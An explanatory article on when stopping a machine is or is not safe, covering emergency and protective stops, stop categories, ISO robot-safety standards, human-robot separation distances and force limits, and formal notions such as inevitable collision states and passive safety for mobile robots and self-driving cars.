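# When stopping is not safe: emergency stops in factory robots, self-driving cars and care robots

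## Safe states, faults and emergency stops

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that a person can use to halt a machine to end or avert danger. Most industrial machines have one, and many also stop by themselves when a part fails or a sensor detects a person. Both kinds of stop are based on the assumption that a machine at rest cannot hurt anyone. This is nearly always true in a factory, but it is less reliable for vehicles in traffic and for robots that carry people or hold them up, as three imagined cases illustrate.

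A robot arm is lifting gearboxes from a conveyor onto a pallet. A worker walks through the light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance to the arm's work area, and the arm halts before the worker can reach it. The worker straightens a gearbox and walks out unhurt.

A self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h in the fast lane of a motorway when its main computer fails. The car brakes to a stop in that lane, where the drivers behind it are covering 33 metres every second.

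An elderly man is walking down a hospital corridor with a robot that supports part of his weight. He trips and begins to fall. The robot's force sensor gives a reading far outside its normal range, which the controller classifies as a fault. The wheels lock, and the robot stays still while the man falls.

All three machines responded as their designers intended, but only the factory robot's response left everyone safe. Explaining the difference requires a few terms.

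### Hazard, risk and the safe state

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a steep staircase. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same staircase poses a small risk in a house of healthy adults and a larger one in a nursing home.

ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) infer that there must be a threshold up to which people accept the risk and beyond which the system counts as unsafe. They add that this is an engineer's view and that the law might demand zero risk.

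A safe state is a condition of the machine in which the risk to people is acceptably low and stays so. A lift standing at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state. A machine can also be in a safe state while moving, as a car is when it is driving normally. A car with its engine off and its handbrake on is in a safe state on a driveway but not in the fast lane, although its condition is the same in both places.

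Stolte and colleagues therefore argue that engineers can judge whether a state is safe only if they also consider neighbouring systems, which for a car include other road users. They cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who treats a safe state as a property of the controlled system, not of the computer controlling it. A computer that has shut itself down correctly may have left a two-tonne vehicle rolling. When a driverless car has to break off a trip, it is meant to reach a stopped condition called the minimal risk condition, but even this is not necessarily a safe state.

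### What happens after a fault

A fault is an abnormal condition, such as a cracked wire, that can cause a part to fail. A failure occurs when the part no longer does its job. Engineers have three common words for how a system behaves when a part fails.

*Fail-safe* means that a fault takes the machine to a safe state, usually by stopping it. The standard example is the air brake on a train. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if a hose bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. Nobody has to notice the fault or act on it. The brakes in most robot arms follow the same principle. An electric current holds them open, and springs close them when the current stops. Stolte and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's view that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. The air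 brake is fail-safe for a burst hose but not for worn-out brake blocks, and if the train is on fire in a tunnel, stopping is the wrong response.

*Fail-silent* means that a faulty part switches itself off instead of sending wrong commands. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, is usually fail-silent. After a fault, it shuts down and a warning light comes on, but the driver can still control the car.

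A *fail-operational* machine keeps working after a fault, perhaps with reduced ability. An airliner has to be built this way because it can't stop in mid-air. If one engine fails, the aircraft flies on with the other.

Stolte and colleagues found that many papers on automated driving use such terms without defining them, and that others define them in conflicting ways. They propose a stricter usage than the common one, in which a "fail-operational" system still delivers its full normal performance and a "fail-degraded" system carries on safely with less, like a car engine in limp-home mode. They drop "fail-silent", partly because silence from a system that should always be active is itself a signal. The looser meaning of "fail-operational" is more useful when all that matters is whether the machine can keep going.

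The words can also apply at several levels of one machine. Stolte and colleagues describe a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. Two electric motors, A and B, steer it instead. Motor A develops a fault and goes limp, producing no turning force. If B alone can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole has lost nothing. If B can supply only part of it, the steering still works, with less in reserve. In both cases the car can keep driving because the faulty motor has stopped.

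Automation changes which of these properties a car needs. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road*, an article about a traffic-jam system that Audi launched in 2017, reports that safety systems in ordinary cars most often respond to a fault by deactivating or resetting the faulty function. That works because the driver is already steering. At level 3 of the usual six-level scale of driving automation, the car watches the road instead of the driver, so switching a function off no longer leads to a safe state. The function has to continue, even if only in reduced form.

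### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person starts an emergency stop, while a safety device, such as a light curtain, a laser scanner or a switch on a gate, starts a protective stop automatically. The two are easy to confuse because the machine may come to rest in the same way in both.

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization, sets the rules for emergency stops. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. It must work at all times and override every other function, but it must not interfere with other protection, such as the means of freeing a trapped person. The stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. An emergency stop button doesn't help someone who hasn't seen the robot arm coming. ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure,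 which manufacturers may not use as a substitute for guards and other safeguards.

A protective stop may happen many times in a shift, whereas an emergency stop should be rare. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that every industrial robot needs an input for protective stops, separate from the emergency stop input, so that the buyer can connect light curtains and door switches.

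### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

"Stop" can mean several different sequences of events. IEC 60204-1, an electrical equipment standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes three, which differ in what happens to the power.

In a **category 0** stop, the power to the motors goes off at once. On a robot arm, the mechanical brakes close at the same moment, and they alone slow it down. The *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, notes that each joint then brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop because no controller guides the machine as it slows. A machine without brakes coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warn users to stay out of the area until it stops. Category 0 is attractive because few parts have to work for the machine to stop. But according to DGUV, stopping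 this way wears out the brakes, which eventually makes the robot less safe.

In a **category 1** stop, the motors keep their power while they bring the arm to rest along its path, and the power is cut once the arm is still. The brakes hardly wear because they only have to hold an arm that has already stopped. However, the stop depends on the drive electronics, which normally do not meet the standard for safety functions. DGUV warns that if they fail just as the stop begins, the motors may run down uncontrolled or even speed up. It considers this unlikely, because the same electronics run the robot during production, where a defect would probably show up first. A safety timer also cuts the power after a set interval, whether or not the arm has stopped, and newer controllers check that the arm is slowing down as it should.

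A **category 2** stop begins in the same way, but the power stays on and the motors hold the arm in place, so the robot can resume work quickly. But a fault could set the arm moving while a person is standing beside it. DGUV therefore accepts category 2 for protective stops only if a safety system monitors the standstill. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, also requires monitoring whenever a stop leaves the power on.

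Even in a factory, cutting the power is not always safe. An electromagnet gripping a steel part will drop it when the current stops. ISO notes that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running through an emergency stop, and the European Union requires that a power failure not cause a machine to drop or throw anything it is holding.

### A person nearby, or a fault in the machine

Manufacturers choose among these categories according to the reason for the stop. In Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, a light curtain or scanner that detects a person triggers category 2, and the red button triggers category 1. A fault or a breach of a safety limit triggers category 0 or, in some cases, category 1. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lets the buyer configure more, but it also allows the power to stay on only after a protective stop, not an emergency stop.

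The pattern exists because a gentle stop depends on working electronics. When a person comes near a robot that is working properly, the only problem is the robot's movement. Its motors, brakes and controller all work, so it can slow down, halt gently and hold its position, and in principle it could also move out of the way. (A formula for the separation distance determines how close the person may come before the arm has to start braking.) When the robot itself is faulty, the electronics that would carry out a gentle stop may have failed, so it makes sense to rely on springs and friction instead.

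A machine can also lack information while its controls still work. If fog blinds a car's cameras, for example, the brakes and steering still work, so the car can stop smoothly, but it can't tell whether it is stopping in a good place.

Confusing these reasons does little harm in a factory cell, because some kind of stop is a suitable response to all of them. Vasic and Billard, in their survey *Safety Issues in Human-Robot Interactions*, report that the American robot standard of the time described shutting the robot off when someone enters its cell as the most effective safeguard. They recommend that a robot stay still even after a collision, because if it springs back from the person it has hit, it may strike someone else who did not expect it to change direction.

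Outside the factory cell, the right way to stop can depend on the reason for stopping. The car on the motorway had a fault and needed its remaining steering to get out of the lane. A category 0 stop would have taken that away as well. The European Union similarly requires that if mobile machinery loses its power steering, the driver can still steer until it stops. The walking robot had no fault. Its user was in danger and its motors could perhaps have held him, but it locked up because a falling man and a broken force sensor can produce the same strange reading. For some machines, such as a two-legged robot that collapses without power, a category 0 stop is dangerous whatever the reason for it.

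### Pressing the button without thinking

A clause of ISO 13850 requires designers to build the emergency stop so that the person who presses it need not consider the effects. This is sensible, because someone who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time to weigh consequences. The designer must therefore weigh them in advance and ensure that the stop will create no additional hazards, and the factory rule assumes that this has been done.

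The designer of a factory robot arm can do this because so much about the surroundings is fixed. The current safety standard for industrial robots, published in its British edition as BSI's *Robotics* (2025), covers workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. Designers of cars and care robots can't assume either condition. Vasic and Billard concluded that few principles from the industrial standards carry over to robots that move among people.

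The rules make some allowance for this. ISO 13850 does not apply to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. European Union rules make the same exception, specifying that it applies when the button would not shorten the stopping time or would not allow the special measures that the danger calls for. ISO 13850 permits an emergency stop to trigger such measures, for example reversing a movement, but does not cover their design. The EU rules' general section on stopping also excludes the travelling function of mobile machinery, which has separate braking and steering requirements.

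A manufacturer can thus learn from these texts that stopping is sometimes unsafe. They contain much less about which conditions in the machine and its surroundings make stopping safe, or about what the machine must do when those conditions are not met.

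## How a factory robot stops near a person

The oldest way to protect a worker from a robot arm is to keep the two apart. A fence surrounds the arm, and opening its gate triggers a protective stop. *Robot safety*, a guide from the machine-fencing maker Axelent, warns buyers not to rely on the fence to contain the arm, although many ask for one that can withstand a blow from it. The safety standards require other means of limiting the arm's travel, such as steel end stops or monitored software limits. Because a fence can bend and people can put their fingers through it, a gap of at least 120 to 200 mm must remain between its outer side and the space the arm can reach.

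Light curtains and laser scanners replace some of the fence where parts and pallets have to pass in and out. But a worker can step through a light curtain and stand behind it, where no beam detects them, and a colleague outside might then restart the arm. Axelent therefore calls for additional safety measures wherever a person could remain inside unnoticed, such as a second scanner that covers the floor of the cell, or a reset button placed where whoever presses it can see the whole cell.

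A light curtain does not slow a person down, so it has to stand far enough from the arm that the arm stops before someone walking through the beams can reach it.

All these safeguards stop work whenever a person enters. That is acceptable if someone goes in twice a shift to clear a jam, but not if a person and a robot are assembling the same product.

### Four ways to share a workspace

In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the specification distinguishes four methods.

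The simplest method is monitored standstill. The robot works at full speed while it is alone, makes a monitored category 2 stop before a person enters the shared area, and stays still until they leave. This suits jobs in which the robot and a worker take turns. For example, the worker can fit a part into the stationary arm's gripper and step back, and the arm then continues without a restart.

In hand guiding, a worker steers the robot's arm by a handle near its tool while the motors carry the weight of a load such as a car door. The handle usually has an enabling switch with three positions, and the arm moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle one. The arm therefore stops if the worker lets go or clenches the switch in fright.

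Speed and separation monitoring lets the person and the robot move at the same time, as long as the arm can always stop before the person reaches it. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), factories usually use the crudest form of this, a light curtain around the robot's workspace. If sensors track the person continuously, the arm can resume by itself once the person has moved away. Some research systems keep the robot working when a person is only about 0.2 m away.

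Power and force limiting is the only one of the four methods that allows a moving robot to hit a person. The arm moves slowly enough, and has enough padding and force sensing, that a collision should cause slight pain at most.

These methods place very different demands on the arm. In *Humanoid robots*, a set of lecture slides from the Czech Technical University, Hoffmann (2024) asks whether separation monitoring needs a specially gentle robot, since the robot stops before contact. A large industrial arm could work if its braking time and distance were known reliably. Force limiting, by contrast, depends on the arm's mass, speed and shape, and on what it is holding.

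### What changed in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 the finished installation, including tools, workpieces and safeguards. The 2011 editions did not cover shared workspaces in detail, so a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplemented them. New editions of both parts appeared in February 2025, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) now includes most of the specification's requirements.

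The new text avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, not a robot on its own, can be shown to be safe to work beside. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group, asked whether it is acceptable for a force-limited robot to handle a knife. The American edition likewise replaces "cobot" with "collaborative application", according to van der Hoeven (2025) in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*.

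In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that the old edition of the standard required the same reliability of nearly every safety function. The new edition sets a default for each function, on a scale of performance levels from a to e. A protective stop, which is automatic, needs level d, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. An emergency stop, triggered by the red button, needs only level c. The stricter default for the protective stop makes sense because workers depend on it every time they approach the arm. Designers can depart from the defaults if they carry out a fuller risk assessment.

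According to Umbreit, the new edition has three types of collaboration: hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting. Monitored standstill remains, but as a safety function with its own clause. The revision also relaxes the control requirements for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and it adds a "normal stop" for times such as the end of a shift.

In September 2026 the European Union recognised both parts as harmonised standards. A manufacturer who follows them can therefore presume that a robot meets the legal requirements they cover.

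Part 2 excludes workplaces open to the public, healthcare, and the lifting or transporting of people. It also excludes the hazards of a mobile platform's movement when an arm is mounted on one. By that rule, the standard could cover the arms of a two-legged robot in a warehouse but not the danger of the robot falling over.

### How far away the person must be

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance that may remain between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. If the person comes closer, the robot must already be stopping. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

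Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 s to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the system reacts and the arm stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 m |
| Sr | Distance the arm covers during the reaction time, before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m |
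| Ss | Distance the arm covers while braking evenly to rest | ½ × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.2 m |
| Zd + Zr | Uncertainty in the measured position of the person (Zd) and of the robot (Zr) | 0.1 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | 1.4 m |

More than half of the 1.4 m comes from the person's own walking, so any delay in stopping the arm adds a lot of distance. If a slow sensor adds a tenth of a second to the reaction time, the distance grows by 0.26 m, because the arm is still moving at full speed. An extra tenth of a second of braking adds 0.21 m.

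A slower arm needs less room. At the braking rate in the example, the distance falls to about 0.9 m at 0.5 m/s and about 0.7 m at 0.25 m/s. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) reverses the calculation, using the current distance to find the highest speed at which the robot may approach the person. With the figures above and a worker 1.0 m away, the limit would be about 0.6 m/s. The arm can then slow down gradually instead of running at full speed until it has to stop.

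Published examples of the required separation distance vary widely. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a small Universal Robots arm, the UR3, moving at 0.5 m/s. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 m for the larger UR10e, using a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, a stopping time of 100 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 50 mm. That figure excludes the intrusion distance and the uncertainty about where the person is. The calculation also uses a top speed of 5 m/s, but an arm braking evenly from that speed over 100 milliseconds would travel 250 mm, not 50 mm. The stopping time and distance fit an arm moving at about 1 m/s, so 0.236 m is too low for one at full speed.

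At the other extreme, the laboratory system in *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) needed 1.97 m between the person and the robot's base, by Hoffmann's account. Better sensing would have saved more space than better brakes, because the system measured the distance to the base and ignored the position of the arm. The researchers therefore had to add the arm's full reach of 0.8 m to the 1.17 m given by the formula.

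Hoffmann notes that the stopping time changes with the arm's posture, speed, planned movement, tool and load, so a designer needs a figure that holds for the worst combination. Part 1 of the new standard (ISO, 2025) includes safety functions for limiting both the stopping time and the stopping distance. The designer also has to assume a speed for the person, usually 1.6 m/s, which is a walking pace. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 m in the half second of the example, more than the entire separation distance.

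All this depends on the sensor detecting the person. Svarny and colleagues used a depth camera and software that recognises human body parts. Hoffmann questions whether either could be certified for this purpose, and says a solution that works 99.9% of the time is not good enough. If workers approach an arm 100 times a shift, such a system would miss one approach every ten shifts on average.

Every term in the formula describes either something that happens before the arm stops or an error in measuring positions. Using the formula therefore means assuming that the danger ends once the robot is still. For an arm bolted to the floor, this is usually right. The worker may walk into it and get a bruise, but nothing else in the cell is moving towards them.

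### How hard the robot may push

Under force limiting, the arm may touch a person while it is moving, so the limits are based on what the body can tolerate. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) distinguishes clamping, in which the robot traps a body part against something solid and the force persists, from free impact, in which the robot bumps into someone who can give way and the force ends quickly. DGUV lists limits on force and pressure for each region of the body, and ISO/TS 15066 adopted the same values. For most regions, the free impact limit is twice the clamping limit.

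| Body region | Clamping force | Free impact force | Clamping pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no value | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

A force of 140 N is roughly the weight of a 14 kg suitcase. An adult weighs about 700 N, so catching a falling person is a different problem. An installation must respect both the force limit and the pressure limit, because a sharp edge can exceed the pressure limit with little force, and a padded arm can knock someone over without much pressure at any point. DGUV wants designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, and it allows no contact at all with sensitive areas such as the eyes and larynx.

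These limits restrict how fast the arm may move. If body tissue behaves like a spring, the peak force of an impact is roughly the speed times the square root of the product of the robot's effective mass and the tissue's stiffness. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues use this model in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), but note that it simplifies a good deal. DGUV gives the hand a stiffness of 75 N/mm. An arm with an effective mass of 16.5 kg would then reach the 280 N limit at about 0.25 m/s, and one of 6.5 kg at about 0.4 m/s. This assumes that the hand cannot move away. If it can, the arm may move faster, but force-limited robots are still slow compared with robots behind fences.

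A robot doesn't have to stop when someone approaches if it slows enough that contact wouldn't injure them. Svarny and colleagues therefore combine separation monitoring with force limiting, so the arm can move fast until a person comes near and then move gently.

The evidence for the limits is uneven. The pressure values come from tests on 100 volunteers, in which a small plunger pressed on the body until the pressure became painful. DGUV set each limit at the third quartile of the results, which implies that about three-quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below that pressure. The force values come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. DGUV considers them conservative, but Behrens and colleagues call them preliminary because they rest on unverified data.

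Behrens and colleagues measured pain thresholds in tests on 112 people at 28 points on the body. A hand-cranked device applied clamping loads, and a pendulum swung into the volunteers a little faster each time until they reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense up before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because it lies close to vital nerves. Men and women had different pain thresholds in some regions of the body, so a single limit would not protect them equally there.

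IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the German accident insurers' research institute, draws on these results. Its example allows impacts of up to 250 N on the back of the hand and 150 N on the arm. The arm limit is about half what the older rule allows. Part of the difference may come from the measuring device, since a softer spring registers a lower force for the same blow.

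The limits will probably change again. The new Part 2 puts them in an informative annex, which offers guidance, but puts the separation distance in a normative annex, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. *Collaborative Safety*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN, reports that work began in June 2025 on a successor to ISO/TS 15066 devoted to these limits.

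Installers do not always apply the limits correctly. IFA reports that earlier studies found many applications that exceeded the limits unnecessarily because their safety settings were wrong. A robot sold for work beside people can still hit them too hard, which supports ISO's decision to assess the application rather than the arm.

### When the arm has stopped but the danger has not

Suppose a robot presses a worker's hand against a metal fixture, detects the collision and stops. The motors switch off and the brakes close, holding the arm where it is crushing the hand. Behrens and colleagues describe the same pattern in force measurements. After an impact the force drops away, but in a clamp it stays constant once the robot has stopped. Pressing the emergency stop would not help. Vasic and Billard's advice that a robot should stay still after a collision suits an impact better than a clamp.

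The standards deal with this partly by making clamping less likely and less severe. ISO 10218 refers designers to a separate standard on the minimum gaps that prevent crushing. DGUV accepts clamping only where it cannot be prevented, and then preferably only of the hands and arms. The lower force limits for clamping keep a trapped person from serious harm while they wait for release.

DGUV also requires that a trapped person always have a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on moving the robot without drive power and require the instruction handbook to cover it. Releasing the brakes can let a raised arm sink under its own weight, which could make things worse if the worker's hand is underneath, so the designer has to know which way each joint will move. ISO 13850 also permits an emergency stop to trigger a reversing movement,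 but that requires working motors and a path that doesn't trap someone else.

A second exception arises when the robot is holding something. In a category 0 stop, a gripper that needs power to stay closed can drop an engine block, as can an electromagnet. The usual remedy is to use a spring to hold the gripper closed and power to open it, so that it keeps its grip when the arm loses power. In a vacuum gripper, a valve and a reserve tank can maintain the suction for a time.

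The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has clauses on loss of power and on holding position, and it requires that a normal stop not release the load unintentionally. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) adds that the revision incorporated guidance on grippers and other tools from a separate technical report. The requirements can conflict, because a gripper that stays closed when the power fails won't drop an engine block but also won't release a trapped hand. The designer has to decide which accident is more likely and provide a manual release for the other.

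Stopping too often is also dangerous, though less directly. *Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC*, a modelling study, examines a robot that pauses whenever the calculated probability of a collision reaches a threshold and resumes when the probability falls. People move unpredictably, so nobody assigning the work can know how long a pause will last, and the delays accumulate. The study models schedules, not the temptation to bypass safety devices. But a worker who has to meet a quota, and whose robot halts every time someone walks past, has a reason to tape over a sensor or tie down a gate switch, which leaves the robot unable to stop for anyone.

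Some provisions in the standards make tampering harder. For gate switches, ISO 10218 refers to ISO 14119, which includes measures against defeating the switches. DGUV requires that nobody be able to deselect or change the safety limits in a way that creates a hazard.

Other measures reduce needless stops. ISO 10218 has rules for muting, in which the control system briefly and automatically suspends a safeguard, for example to let a pallet pass through a light curtain without halting the arm. *Human–Machine Differentiation* proposes that the robot distinguish people from driverless vehicles and other machines instead of treating every moving object as a person. Umbreit writes that the normal stop is also meant to curb misuse, because workers who needed an ordinary way to halt the machine have been using the red emergency-stop button.

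## When standing still is safe: the conditions and a formal test

Stopping a factory arm is safe because five conditions hold. The arm stays put when its power is off. Nothing else in the cell will run into it. Nobody relies on it for support or needs it to move. It can come to rest before it hurts anyone, and a technician can attend to it within minutes. Factory designers seldom have to consider these conditions separately, because a well-planned cell meets all five.

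Other machines meet only some of these conditions. The table compares the arm with a car in a motorway lane, a humanoid (a two-legged robot with arms) and a patient lift (a powered hoist that raises a person out of bed in a sling).

| Condition | Factory arm | Car on a motorway | Humanoid | Patient lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays put without power | Yes, its brakes spring closed | Yes, once a brake has stopped it | No, it falls over | Usually, if its drive locks |
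| Nothing will run into it | Yes, the cell keeps traffic out | No | Depends on the place | Yes, in a bedroom or ward |
| Nobody depends on its support or movement | Usually, unless it has trapped a hand | No, its passengers need it to leave the lane | Depends on the task | No, a person is hanging from it |
| It can stop before the harm happens | Yes, if the separation distance is right | Often not, at motorway speed | Not always, as it may need another step | Yes, it moves slowly |
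| Someone can soon attend to it | Yes | Not soon, and helpers are in danger too | Probably in a warehouse, perhaps not in a home | Only if a carer is there |

Standing still is safe only when all five conditions are met. A patient lift that loses power may stop gently in a quiet room and hold its position, but still leave a frightened person hanging half a metre above the bed. Some conditions may also be met one minute and not the next. A humanoid robot stays put without power when it is sitting on a bench, but not when it is standing.

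Even a slow knock can be a problem for a stationary robot. *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) describes this as one of the hardest cases, because when a robot hits something while driving, its direction of travel is at least known. In the experiment, a sliding dummy struck a stationary wheeled robot at 0.5 m/s. The robot detected the contact within 45 to 95 milliseconds, depending on the type of bumper, and then rolled away in the direction of the push. The designers had set it to travel about half a metre. When they made it respond as if it were very light, it accelerated so fast that it tipped over. Giving way is gentler than staying still, as Vasic and Billard advise, but it requires working motors and clear floor behind the robot.

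People can depend on a robot's movement without touching it. *On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots* (2018) describes a robot that watches two other objects, estimates the probability that they will collide, and drives between them if a collision is likely enough and soon enough. If a protective stop halted this robot halfway, the person it was moving to shield would be hit.

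An object the robot is holding can also do harm while the robot is still. In *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle (2013) describes hazards from interactions between an object a robot is handling and other objects nearby, and reports that neither the standards nor the research of the time addressed them. One of Ertle's experiments involved ironing. A robot that froze while ironing could leave the hot iron on the cloth, and the safe response would be to lift the iron off before stopping.

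### States with no way out

Robotics researchers have a stricter test of whether a machine is safe where it is. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the machine does. A state includes the machine's speed and heading as well as its position.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall that blocks the whole road, 15 m ahead. Its maximum braking is 6 m/s², so it needs almost 19 m to stop and is already in an inevitable collision state, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. As LaValle explains in *The region of inevitable collision*, the danger zone in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed, so at 30 m/s the car would need 75 m to stop.

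LaValle also gives a special case that resembles the factory, a machine that stays still whenever its controls are at zero. If the obstacles are fixed, such a machine is in an inevitable collision state only when it is already touching an obstacle, so it can avoid every collision by halting. If the obstacles can move, a stationary machine can also be in an inevitable collision state, like a car stalled on a level crossing when the approaching train can no longer stop.

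The remaining states are those from which the machine can avoid a collision forever. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* calls this set of states the viability kernel, a term from mathematics. Pek and Althoff, who work on self-driving cars, use the term invariably safe set for a region in which a vehicle can remain safe indefinitely.

Such a set can include a moving machine, such as a car that keeps a safe following distance. It includes a stopped car only if the surroundings allow the car to stay there safely, so a car stopped in the fast lane is excluded.

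The definition concerns only collisions, so it captures some of the five conditions better than others. LaValle describes a car that cannot reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley. The car can avoid hitting anything by stopping and staying there, so it is not in an inevitable collision state. LaValle says it is more like being trapped, and its passengers still need someone to get them out. The same test would count a patient lift as safe if it stopped with a patient suspended in mid-air, because the lift would not hit anything.

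### Why a robot cannot rule out every collision

Ideally, a robot would never enter an inevitable collision state. *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009) explains why nobody can guarantee this in general. To check whether a state is an inevitable collision state, the robot would need to know everything about its surroundings and how they will change into the indefinite future. In practice, it sees a limited area and can predict what happens there for a limited time.

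One response is to prepare for everything others might do. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) represents each moving object by a disc containing every place it could have reached at its top speed. For a pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 m/s, the disc has a radius of 15 m after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute. Eventually the discs cover the whole area, including the spot where the robot is standing, so no plan counts as safe.

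Stronger results exist for special cases. Bouraine and colleagues cite a proof that a robot can always avoid collisions if its top speed is a certain multiple of everyone else's, but note that such assumptions rarely hold in the real world. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports guarantees that last indefinitely in only two cases.

Researchers have therefore looked for weaker guarantees that a robot can keep. Fraichard sums up the approach in the magazine *ERCIM News*, writing that it is better to guarantee less than to guarantee nothing.

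### Passive safety and passive friendly safety

A robot has passive safety if it is at rest whenever a collision occurs. Maček and colleagues define a state as passively safe if at least one way of braking from that state brings the robot to rest before it touches anything.

Bouraine and colleagues turned this into a navigation program called PassAvoid. At each step, the program considers a sample of possible commands. It keeps those after which the robot could still brake to rest without a collision, even if everything around it moved in the worst possible way. If the robot starts from rest, at least one suitable command is always available, because the braking that the program checked a moment earlier is still possible. (Safety filters use similar checks to screen the commands of another controller.)

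The program also has to allow for what the robot can't see. It treats every point on the edge of the visible area as an object that might start moving towards the robot. It can ignore everything beyond the edge, because anything hidden there has to cross the edge to reach the robot.

This caution can force a car to drive very slowly. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Nolte and colleagues, 2018) describes a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, or 11 m/s, while a parked van hides two people waiting to cross. If a pedestrian could step out from behind the van 1 m from the car's path, at 1.5 m/s, the car would have to stop within 0.67 s. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 6 m/s², it could pass the van at no more than 2.2 m/s, about 8 km/h.

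If everyone followed the same rule, nobody would collide, because a collision requires at least one party to be moving and a passively safe party never touches anything while it moves. To apply the rule, the designer needs to know only a top speed for the objects around the robot. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) uses the rule as a backup for when pedestrians do something the robot did not predict. The paper equates avoiding inevitable collision states with being able to stop in time. That is reasonable in a crowd, where people can walk round a stationary robot, but not on a motorway.

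The weakness of passive safety is that it does not restrict where the robot stops. Bouraine and colleagues note that a robot at rest always counts as passively safe, even if something is hitting it. Maček and colleagues give the example of a robot driving along a railway track. It has time to stop before a train arrives, so its plan is passively safe, but the train may be unable to stop in time.

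They therefore propose a stronger guarantee, passive friendly safety. If a collision occurs, the robot must already be at rest, and the other party must have had enough time to slow down and stop. They define this as a braking path that stays free of collisions until the robot has stopped, and then for as long as the slowest-stopping object nearby needs to brake. On the railway, the robot would have to allow for the train's braking time and stay off the track unless it could get clear. The drawback is that the designer must know how well other people's vehicles brake and assume that their drivers want to avoid a crash.

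### What Mitsch and colleagues proved

In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved that a broad class of controllers for wheeled robots meets this definition.

Their robot drives forward in arcs on a flat surface, and its controller makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. It may always brake, and it may stay stopped if it is already at rest. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if the nearest obstacle is more than a certain distance away. The obstacles can change speed and direction as they like, up to a top speed V. For passive safety, the distance is:

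v²/2b + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

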